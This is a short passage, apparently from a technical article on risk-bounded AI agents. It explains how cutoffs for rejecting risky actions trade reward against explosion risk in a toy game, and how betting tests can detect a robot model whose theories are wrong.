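The method was tested on a game with ten actions and up to 25 rounds, in which an unusually high reward causes an explosion and ends the game. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, including the true one. With a very low cutoff, the system rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but it earned little. With a high cutoff, explosions were frequent. A 5% guarantee would need a cutoff below 0.00005, at the cautious end of this range. Even perfect knowledge of the risk wasn't enough to prevent explosions when the risk limit was too lenient,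 because a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

The bound also fails if neither theory on the list is true. If the robot's true success rate is 0.6, the chance of a drop is 40% instead of at most 20%. A betting test doesn't need a list that includes the true rate. A bettor who forecasts 0.8 against the model's 0.9 would typically reach 20 units after about 15 grasps, because 0.8 is closer to the truth. The operator can also use universal inference to test whether either theory fits. With a rival forecast of 0.6, rejecting both theories would take about 29 grasps, and the robot would drop about 12 objects.
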